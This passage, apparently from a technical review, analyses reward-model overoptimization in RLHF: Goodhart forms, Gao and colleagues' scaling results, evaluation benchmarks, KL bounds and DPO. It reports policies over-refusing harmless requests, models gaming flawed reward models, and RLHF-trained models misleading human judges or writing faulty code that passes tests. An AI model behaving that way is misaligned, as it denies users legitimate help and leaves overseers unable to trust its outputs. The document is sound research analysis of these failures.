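A preference for long answers is also the standard example for the second explanation. Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate *extremal Goodhart*, another of Manheim and Garrabrant's forms, in which a proxy tracks quality over the ordinary range of cases but not at the extremes. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model learns to reward length, and the data contain no examples of answers that are too long. Optimization then makes answers longer than any the labellers compared, past the point where extra words help. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

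Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason that the gold reward falls, and they attribute most of the coefficient b in their formulas to it. On this account, the optimizer doesn't need to search for flaws in the reward model. A person who had never seen the reward model would also get too high a score for writing a 2,000-word answer to a simple question. Gao and colleagues describe the decrease in b with larger reward models as "smooth improvements in model robustness", but in the terms above they mean better generalization.

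*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a case that looks similar, with refusals instead of length. It concerns a harmlessness reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. When researchers weighted harmlessness heavily, policies refused even to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a second one not used in training scored them low. The problem affected every training method compared, but it did not arise on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts are harmful, so refusing is correct. Presumably the reward model learned to favor refusing harmful requests and extended this to harmless ones.

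### Why mild noise cannot cause the decline

Gao and colleagues reach extremal Goodhart partly by elimination. The simplest alternative is *regressional Goodhart*, in which the proxy is the gold reward plus random noise. Write r = g + ε as before, and let g and ε be independent, each with an average of zero. If both follow normal distributions, then

expected g, given r = r · Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(ε))

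If the signal and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, it brings a fifth of a point. The fraction is never negative, so more optimization always helps, though by less than the proxy reward suggests. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds if the noise stays within a narrow enough range. They use it to interpret the coefficient a. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which a falls short of that slope measures the noise. Noise of this kind explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why it later falls.

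The elimination depends on the assumption that the noise is mild, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model might instead score most responses exactly right but add 10 points to one in 1,000, chosen at random. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 3 is almost certainly excellent, while one that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary response that received the extra points. With more optimization, the gold reward would rise and then fall, even though the errors are unrelated to unfamiliarity. The errors in the robustness explanation are likewise rare, large and scattered, and the formula excludes them by assuming mild noise.

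Best-of-n samples from the same distribution that produced the training data, but it can select responses from parts of that distribution that the data barely covered. The 90,000 training pairs contained 180,000 responses, of which roughly three would rank in the top 1/60,000 for their prompts. The reward model was selecting responses that extreme at the end of the longest experiment, where n = 60,000. Three examples spread over different prompts are hardly more useful to a learned predictor than none. At n = 1,000, the equivalent number is 180.

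### Does held-out error predict overoptimization?

If overoptimization comes from ordinary prediction error, the usual measure of that error, loss on held-out comparisons, should indicate how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis that two reward models with equal held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They trained proxy reward models with many combinations of size and data, then plotted each proxy's held-out loss against the gold reward of the response it scored highest out of 1,000. They call the result "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

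The robustness explanation gives no reason to expect this, since size and data may trade off differently for rare, enormous errors than for common ones. If held-out loss were all one needed to know, worst-case error would not be a separate problem. But the plot stops at n = 1,000, before much of the decline, and most of its points average several random seeds. Averaging hides any differences between reward models that have the same loss but different weak spots, which are the differences that matter here.

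Later results give the hypothesis less support. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models' accuracy relates to the policies trained on them, also in a synthetic setting. They report in the paper's slides that reward models with similar accuracy "can behave quite differently in terms of overoptimization". This doesn't refute the hypothesis outright, because accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. It records which response won and ignores the margin. But the result does show that one common measure of average performance misses differences in overoptimization.

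Public benchmarks also poorly predict the results of optimizing against a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' preferences, compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with rankings of the same models by results after optimization. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, ran from 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-n and from 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with the study having ranked only six reward models. If so, a few swaps in rank could change the correlations a great deal. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores gave a rough indication of PPO results among weak reward models. Among decent ones, whose scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, the resulting policies were all about equally good.

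In the same study, results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when the PPO prompts differed from those the reward model was trained on. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark then failed to improve the policy at all. This fits the generalization explanation well. On that explanation, success depends on the reward model's accuracy on the prompts and responses of the particular training run, and a benchmark score is a poor guide to that accuracy.

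If so, a better-chosen test set should predict better. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this with 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, where a response is either right or wrong. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to both the proxy reward and the true one. They defined the *degree of overoptimization* as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one, so it is 0 when the curves coincide. Measuring it for a single reward model took over 500,000 responses. They then built 16 small test sets from correct and incorrect solutions and used r², which is 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well scores on each set predicted the degree of overoptimization.

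| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | Reward model passes if | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | the correct one scores higher | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | the correct one scores higher | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a randomly chosen model | the correct one scores higher | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, one GPT-4o answer in different styles | the correct one beats all 3 | 0.21 |
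| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from randomly chosen models | (average over the 9 pairs) | 0.85 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from randomly chosen models | the correct one beats all 9 | 0.94 |

These figures are for one of two policies, and the other gave somewhat lower values in much the same order. The first design is the one used by RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. It fails partly because the human-written solutions were about half as long as GPT-4o's rewrites, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length and style. The best designs drew on many different language models.

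This result comes close to separating the two explanations. The test responses came from other models and were not selected for high scores from the reward model under test, yet its accuracy on them predicted overoptimization almost perfectly. If a reward model's only serious errors were on responses that an optimizer must seek out, it should have done well on this test and still failed under optimization.

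There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. First, the 14 reward models varied a good deal in quality, and better models tend to do better at everything, so a strong correlation across all 14 is compatible with the large differences Wen and colleagues found between models of equal accuracy. Second, the best predictor in the table is itself a mild worst-case test, because a reward model passes only if it ranks the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. This test predicted better than the average over the same nine pairs. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) similarly reports that pessimistic evaluations of reward models are more informative about the resulting policies than average performance is.

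A reward model's accuracy can correlate weakly with its policy's final quality for reasons other than overoptimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures accuracy separately on the initial policy's own responses and on other models' responses, as well as how widely the scores for the initial policy's responses vary. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides little signal to learn from, so its policy may end up mediocre without being overoptimized. In a simpler comparison, accuracy does seem to help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and its 4-billion-parameter one 75.6%. In one set of training runs, their policies averaged 40.9 and 38.2 respectively on four benchmarks. This comparison covers only two reward models, and the figures are the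 developers' own.

### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) works out theoretically how much protection low average error gives when training data are thin in places. It measures a policy by its *regret*, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. The distribution D of the reward model's training data is *safe* if every reward model whose average error on D is at most ε, as a fraction of the range of true rewards, leads to a policy with regret below some limit L.

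The first result is reassuring. If D gives every possible response at least some probability, then some ε is small enough to make D safe. But the ε for which they can prove safety is proportional to the probability of the rarest response in D, and they show that this bound can be improved by a factor of at most √2. The second result starts from a fixed ε. D is unsafe if two conditions hold:

- some policy has regret of at least L
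- D gives a total probability below ε to everything that policy produces

The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, which it scores above all others. Those responses are so rare in D that the average error stays below ε, yet an optimizer will pick them every time.

A made-up example with one prompt and three possible responses shows the sizes involved.

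| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | 69.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer in a rare style | 0.01% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, which is within a limit of ε = 0.001. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so its regret is 1. To rule this out, the developer would have to get the average error below 0.0001, because an error of that size is enough to raise the harmful answer's score from 0 to 1, equal to the good answer's. If the harmful answer made up one billionth of the data, the average error would have to be below one billionth, and no one can train a reward model for language to that standard.

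A KL penalty gives only limited protection. If the reference policy produces the three responses in the same proportions as the training data and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 88% of the time. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers this to 4%. But if the learned reward for the harmful answer were 3 instead of 2, the rate would return to 86%, even though the average error would still be only 0.0003. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that, for any penalty strength, the guarantee fails if the reference policy makes some bad response to each prompt improbable enough. Language models easily meet this condition because they give most possible responses a tiny probability.

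Choosing the training data carefully may not restore the guarantee either. Suppose there are 1,000 bad ways of answering that never overlap, such as harmful answers in 1,000 different styles. Their shares of the training data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one style has a share of 0.001 or less. With ε = 0.001, every possible D is therefore unsafe. Fluri and colleagues think such conditions are not unusual for chatbots. Their example of a rare style is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

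These results support the generalization explanation less than they seem to, although its proponents can cite them as proof that thin coverage is dangerous. The theorem concerns only whether a dangerous reward model exists, not how likely training is to produce one, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from such cases. The reward model in the example is also right about 99.99% of responses and badly wrong about the rest, which is a robustness failure by the earlier definitions. Favouring the generalization explanation also requires evidence that real reward models do worse on unfamiliar responses in general.

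### New prompts and new responses

Hong and colleagues provide such evidence. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, using an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard. They then tested the reward models on familiar and new prompts, each with responses from familiar and new language models. They report accuracy for familiar prompts with responses from familiar models, and Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, for the other three combinations. If ties are ignored, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, so all four results can go on one scale.

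| Reward model | Both familiar | New prompts | New response sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 85% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85% | 85% | 80% | 79% |

New prompts make almost no difference, but new sources of responses cause a drop of three to six points, whether or not the prompts are also new. This matters because optimization can change the responses a lot while the prompts stay much the same. None of the four new language models had been trained against these reward models, so selection for high scores cannot explain the drop.

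Unfamiliarity may not explain all of it, though. The 17 original sources ranged from Pythia-12B, an early open model, to GPT-4, so their responses must often have differed obviously in quality. The four new sources were all small instruction-following models of 1.7 to about 7 billion parameters. Their responses were probably closer in quality and so harder to rank, even for a reward model trained on many like them.

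Hong and colleagues also propose a mechanism. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and computes the score from it:

r(x, y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

Here h is the hidden state, W is a fixed set of weights in the final layer, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between h and W. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses grows. Hong and colleagues found that ‖W‖ stays near 1 throughout training, so the network widens the gap mainly by pushing hidden states apart, and their lengths vary more and more. An unfamiliar response can then get an extreme score if its hidden state is very long. Hong and colleagues call this dispersion the main source of overoptimization.

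Hong and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by a small constant. The penalty reduced the dispersion and modestly improved nearly every result in the table. For the larger Qwen model, agreement when both the prompts and the sources were new rose from 79% to 81%. The effect on policies was clearer. When they trained a policy against the ordinary reward model, its gold reward stopped improving about halfway through, but it kept rising when they used the penalized reward model. In a separate run with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty cut the average length of the policy's answers from 2,180 to 1,337 and slightly raised their win rate on a standard benchmark, from 8.4% to 9.0%. This is what one would expect if the ordinary reward model had been overrating length.

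The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for these results. As written, the penalty depends only on the batch's average score, so a batch with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty, and it is unclear why the penalty should limit the spread of scores. If magnitude were the whole problem, dividing out the magnitude of the scores during training should have helped, but the method that did this performed worst in almost every test. The gold reward under the ordinary reward model also levelled off without falling, so the experiment did not reproduce the decline that both explanations are meant to account for.

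### A shift driven by the reward model's own scores

The main objection to the generalization explanation is that optimization doesn't produce an ordinary distribution shift. When a hospital applies a diagnostic model to patients from another city, the patients may be unfamiliar, but nobody chose them because the model misjudges them. Under best-of-n, the reward model's scores alone determine the shift, so two responses with equal scores keep the same relative probability however large n becomes.

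Selecting responses by their scores can turn a reward model's unreliability into a consistent bias. Suppose its scores for some unfamiliar kind of response are off by +2 or −2 with equal chance. A policy that wrote such responses for reasons unrelated to their scores would get the right score on average. Now take two of these responses of equal quality and keep the one with the higher score. There is a one-quarter chance that both are underrated, and otherwise the one kept is overrated, so its average error is +1. With more responses to choose from, the average error approaches +2. Hong et al. and Kim et al. measured accuracy on unselected responses, which can reveal that the reward model is unreliable but leaves out the effect of selection.

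Defenders of the generalization view can accept that scores steer the policy and still hold that poor generalization causes the harm. A reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses are often systematic. A model that has learned to reward length overrates nearly all very long answers, and one that has learned to reward refusals overrates nearly all refusals of harmless questions. In such cases the bias exists before any selection. Optimization explains why the policy produces these responses, but the reward model would overrate them just as much if the policy produced them by accident.

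The disagreement is therefore about whether a reward model's errors are mostly systematic or mostly random in the region that optimization reaches. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds should tend to share systematic errors but differ in their random ones.

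## Two views that reject the choice

One view is that a reward model's average error and worst-case error may be the same mistakes weighted differently, rather than separate problems as both explanations assume. A held-out test weights each mistake by how often the reference policy writes such responses, and optimization can make those responses far more common. Another view is that the fault may lie outside the reward model, in human judgements that poorly measure what people want.

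### One error counted in two ways

Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses has a flaw that makes the reward model score it 5 points too high, above all unflawed responses. The reward model scores everything else correctly, so its average error is 0.0005 points. A random pair of responses includes a flawed one 0.02% of the time, so the flaw can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. In a held-out set of 10,000 comparisons, the size that Gao and colleagues used, about two would include a flawed response.

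Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, or 0.1% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000. At n = 10,000 the average error of the returned responses is 3.2 points, over 6,000 times the original figure, though the reward model is the same. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary responses would conclude that it generalizes very well, while one who tested it on the output of best-of-10,000 would conclude that it isn't robust.

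*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes how a language model used as a judge may agree better with reference labels on ordinary examples and still make a small class of mistakes that hardly affects measured agreement but dominates the optimized policy.

A standard inequality makes the connection exact. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Then

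average error under the optimized policy ≤ √(C·ε²)

In the example, ε² is 0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025. For the reference policy, C is 1, so the bound is 0.05. For a policy that writes only flawed responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy, C is 10,000 and the bound is 5, which is the worst-case error.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base their theory of response selection on these two quantities. They prove that no selection method can guarantee coming closer than ¼·√(C·ε²) to the true reward of a good comparison policy, where C is now the comparison policy's own ratio. The same average error therefore allows a larger shortfall in true reward when good responses are rare under the reference policy.

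### What a KL budget allows

Since developers usually limit optimization by KL divergence, it matters how common a budget of K nats lets a rare flaw become. Let q be the flaw's probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the optimized one. Sorting responses into flawed and unflawed discards information, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so

K ≥ p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

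*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about mathematics, uses the same step with correct solutions in place of flawed responses. To simplify the inequality, note that p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is never below −log 2, and that the remaining term in 1 − q is never negative. This leaves K ≥ p·log(1/q) − log 2, or

p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q)

For the flaw in the example, log(1/q) is 9.2. The last column of the table uses the first, exact inequality, which gives slightly lower limits than the simplified one.

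| Draws (n) | KL in nats | Best-of-n returns the flaw | Most that any policy could at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% | 100% |

A small budget therefore limits how often the flaw can appear. At 0.1 nats, no policy can show it in more than 2.3% of its responses, however highly the reward model scores those responses. Above 9.2 nats, a level that Gao and colleagues' longest runs passed, every response could be flawed.

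The two percentage columns differ because best-of-n makes all high-scoring responses more likely, while another policy could use its whole budget to exploit the flaw. Reinforcement learning could in principle come close to the limit if it finds the flaw.

Making a flaw rarer doesn't lower the limit by much. If the flaw occurred in one response in 10 million instead of one in 10,000, the limit at 1.4 nats would fall only from 21% to 11%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that under a fixed KL budget, the highest probability a policy can give a rare action with original probability q shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/q). Under a budget on the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1, it shrinks in proportion to √q. With the chi-squared budget that best-of-10 uses, about 4.3, the limit would be 2.1% for the original flaw and 0.07% for the rarer one.

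These are limits on harm, and a policy may do much less harm than they allow. Wahi gives a case with three equally likely responses, one of which the evaluator overrates by 1 point. One policy lowers the overrated response's share to 15% and gives the other two 70% and 15%. It has a divergence of 0.28 nats and an average error of 0.15. Another policy has a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the overrated response's share to 40%, so its average error is 0.4.

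Limiting harm doesn't guarantee any benefit either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy may be no better than the reference policy, because nearly all of its extra score comes from a few enormously overrated responses.

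### The older argument about images

Researchers had a similar dispute about adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the classifiers' failures under attack follow from ordinary errors on noisy images, whereas many researchers saw them as a peculiar defect of neural networks.

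Take a correctly classified image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number that encodes it. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset consist of 3,072 numbers each, so noise of this strength typically moves an image a distance of 5.54. The nearest error is then more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the classifier gets 99% of noisy copies right. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one that leads to the boundary.

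The same shift produces only a small KL divergence. Moving the centre of the noise by 0.23 toward the boundary raises the error rate from 1% to 50%, with a divergence of 2.7 nats.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the predicted distances in several networks. In one case, a classifier got 0.21% of an image's noisy copies wrong. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and an attack found one at 0.159. They also cite a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. It states that, at a given error rate in noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within d of an error. In their view, research on attacks and on distribution shift addressed essentially the same problem.

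Later work accepted much of the geometry but questioned what it means in practice. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and fooled the typical classifier on about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, up to twice the size of the successful attack. At least one of these changes caused an error on only 0.17% of those images. The figure was 2.6% at up to five times the attack's size and 41% at ten times. Sutton and colleagues also start from a locally flat boundary, and prove that the number of random trials needed to find such an error grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their experiments, training on noisy images did little against attacks and greatly reduced accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues had reported a moderate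 benefit.

So even when average and worst-case error have the same source, measuring one may be a very inefficient way to learn about the other. The rare flaw in the reward model is much easier to find than the errors in these images, but a tester would still have to check about 30,000 random responses without finding it to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 10,000.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that adversarial errors differ from ordinary test errors in kind as well as in frequency. On an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary between classes, where people also found the images hard. Attacks produced obvious mistakes almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacks to images that the task could have generated, 90% of the errors disappeared,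 and the rest resembled ordinary test errors. By analogy, a policy may mostly encounter a reward model's ordinary errors while it still writes natural text, but may encounter a different kind of error once it drifts into strange text.

Ford and colleagues themselves found one exception. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small attacks but did no better on noisy images, so improving worst-case performance doesn't always improve average performance on shifted inputs.

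### How rare the harmful errors are

The one-error view is right about the arithmetic but doesn't give a value for q. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that an outcome with zero probability under the reference policy remains impossible at any finite KL divergence from that policy. Language models give nearly every text some probability, so in practice it matters how small that probability is.

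Kwa and colleagues measured this for one error. They used an automated search to find text that Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, would score highly. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for responses from the language model Llama 2-chat. The text's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340. A policy that used it for 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama 2-chat by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of proxy reward. By the bound above, a policy with a budget of 10 nats could use it at most 0.8% of the time. In theory, a policy could use this text often enough for the worst-case error to dominate its average error, but no reasonable amount of optimization would produce such a policy.

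That figure is for a single string. Other texts may exploit the same weakness, and their combined probability could be much higher. Kwa and colleagues also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2-chat and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed, with no sign of extreme outliers. This is reassuring about common errors, but a sample that size would contain only one or two responses with a flaw that occurs once in 10,000.

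The shape of the gold reward curve also depends on how rare the errors are. Wahi calculated the curve exactly for two faulty evaluators, using a reference policy with five possible outputs. One evaluator overrates two poor outputs that the policy produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Under best-of-n, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight draws, then falls toward 0.10 as the rarer of the two is selected more often. The other evaluator overrates a worthless output that the policy already produces half the time. With this evaluator, the true reward falls from the start, reaching 0.18 at two draws.

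In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose before it fell, so the reward model's worst errors were probably uncommon among the reference policy's responses. But the peak alone doesn't show whether those errors were a few large, isolated flaws or a broad class of responses that the reward model consistently misjudges, since either could produce a peak if the reference policy rarely wrote the affected responses.

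### A fault in the measure

So far, an error has meant a gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward. But the judgements used to train a reward model can also be wrong. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, quoted earlier, calls overoptimization a "measurement/metric problem" and describes reward-model accuracy as a proxy for a proxy. The reward model predicts the preference data imperfectly, and the data only partly capture what people value.

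Gao and colleagues call the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which their design left out, a second source of overoptimization. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If r is the proxy reward, g is the score implied by the labels and u is the value that people would assign with enough time and information, the total error is

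r − u = (r − g) + (g − u)

A reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would remove the first gap and leave the second.

The second gap can't explain the curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. The labels were correct by construction, and g and u were the same, yet the gold reward still fell. If the labels had been at fault, the larger proxies would have reproduced their errors more faithfully, because they learned from the labels better. Instead, the larger proxies withstood more optimization.

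The proxy reward is itself the faulty metric, but this is true under both the robustness and the generalization explanations, which differ over why it is faulty. Lambert's own list of causes, taken from a talk by John Schulman, includes a reward model that overfits its training data, which is a generalization failure in the terms used here.

Label error can still add to the decline in practice. According to Lambert, average users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one, prefer long answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. A reward model that learned this preference from their votes would predict the votes correctly. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and it took second place. When the version Meta released was ranked later, it placed far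 lower. These rankings came directly from users' votes, but they don't show which version's answers were more useful.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of a model's outputs with known correct answers, before and after the model's RLHF training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid them bonuses for correct judgements and did not tell them which model had produced each output.

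| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs; reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

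Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to write. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong.

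This is strong evidence that optimization can make human judgement a worse measure, but it isn't quite overoptimization, because correctness stayed about the same instead of falling. The experiment also doesn't isolate label error. The second reward model was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes, so some of the evaluators' mistakes may reflect haste. The programming reward wasn't a learned reward model.

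The results suggest a way to tell the two gaps apart. If the policy is exploiting places where the reward model departs from human judgement, people's ratings should fall as optimization continues. If it is exploiting mistakes that people also make, their ratings may keep rising, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues could detect these mistakes in the question-answering task because groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answers.

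## Does the decline require a search aimed at one model's errors?

The decline that Gao and colleagues measured came from the proxies' own errors, not from mistaken labels. The two explanations differ on how the optimizer reached those errors.

If the decline is a robustness failure, an optimizer can find the harmful errors only by using the reward model's own scores. The decline should be smaller when the search is weaker and larger when the search targets that model's errors more precisely. Another reward model trained on the same comparisons should give the resulting responses lower scores, because it makes errors on different responses.

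If overoptimization is a generalization failure, any change that moves a policy toward unfamiliar responses will expose the reward model's errors, even a change made without using the reward model. Other reward models trained on the same comparisons should mostly make the same mistakes, and how far the policy has moved should matter more than how well it searches.

Several experiments bear on these predictions, though the researchers mostly ran them for other reasons and each leaves something uncontrolled.

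### Selection without learning

Best-of-n is about the weakest search that still uses a reward model. It computes no gradients, and the reference policy can write all n responses before the reward model scores any of them, so the scores cannot affect what it writes. The reward model only determines which response is chosen, and a choice among 60,000 carries at most 16 bits of information.

Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward still fell under best-of-n sampling, where the candidates came from the same policy that had generated the proxies' training data. The decline therefore doesn't require an optimizer that learns from its successes, or text that the reference policy would never generate. But best-of-n still uses the reward model's scores to choose a candidate, which is compatible with both explanations.

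Reinforcement learning is a useful comparison with best-of-n because it builds on its successes, with each PPO step starting from the policy the previous step produced. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. If learning let PPO find reward-model errors that independent sampling misses, PPO should have a lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward.

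PPO's gold reward was lower than best-of-n's early in the runs but reached a higher peak. On this evidence, PPO, the more capable search, did not do more damage for the proxy score it gained. But the comparison isn't clean, because PPO can also teach a policy to write good responses that it would rarely have produced before, which raises the gold reward for reasons unrelated to the proxy's errors.

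### Training with no reward model to query

Direct alignment methods remove the separate reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rearranging the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β), gives the reward for which a particular policy π would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

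DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the prompt term cancels and what remains is

loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Developers minimize the DPO loss over the policy's parameters, using a fixed dataset of comparisons. The policy generates no responses during training, so there are none to score. If the decline required an optimizer that tries out responses and reinforces the high-scoring ones, DPO should not show it.

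Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does show the decline. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logarithmic loss with a squared error and a hinge loss respectively. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of β, which led to different amounts of KL divergence. Instead of using a gold reward model, they had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

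With all three methods, as KL divergence increased, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary more often at first and then less often. Runs with a weak constraint typically did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models declined almost at once. The largest models declined less, and under IPO they showed little or no decline. The pattern also appeared with a different model, Gemma2-2B, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

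Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well. These fits show that the win rates rise and then fall, but they give little evidence about whether the same process causes the decline.

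DPO still optimizes a reward. The expression β log(π/π_ref) is an *implicit reward*, and the policy is by construction the optimal one for it. DPO can therefore be seen as fitting a reward model and optimizing it fully in a single step, so any error in the implicit reward carries over directly to the policy. But extending the robustness explanation to DPO on these grounds gives up much of what makes that explanation distinctive, because DPO's training does not sample responses, score them and reinforce the ones that score highly. The errors enter because training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others that appear in no comparison.

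Rafailov and colleagues use an example to show how little the loss does to prevent this. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy can do this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 0.1% and the other 99.8% to C, which appears in neither comparison.

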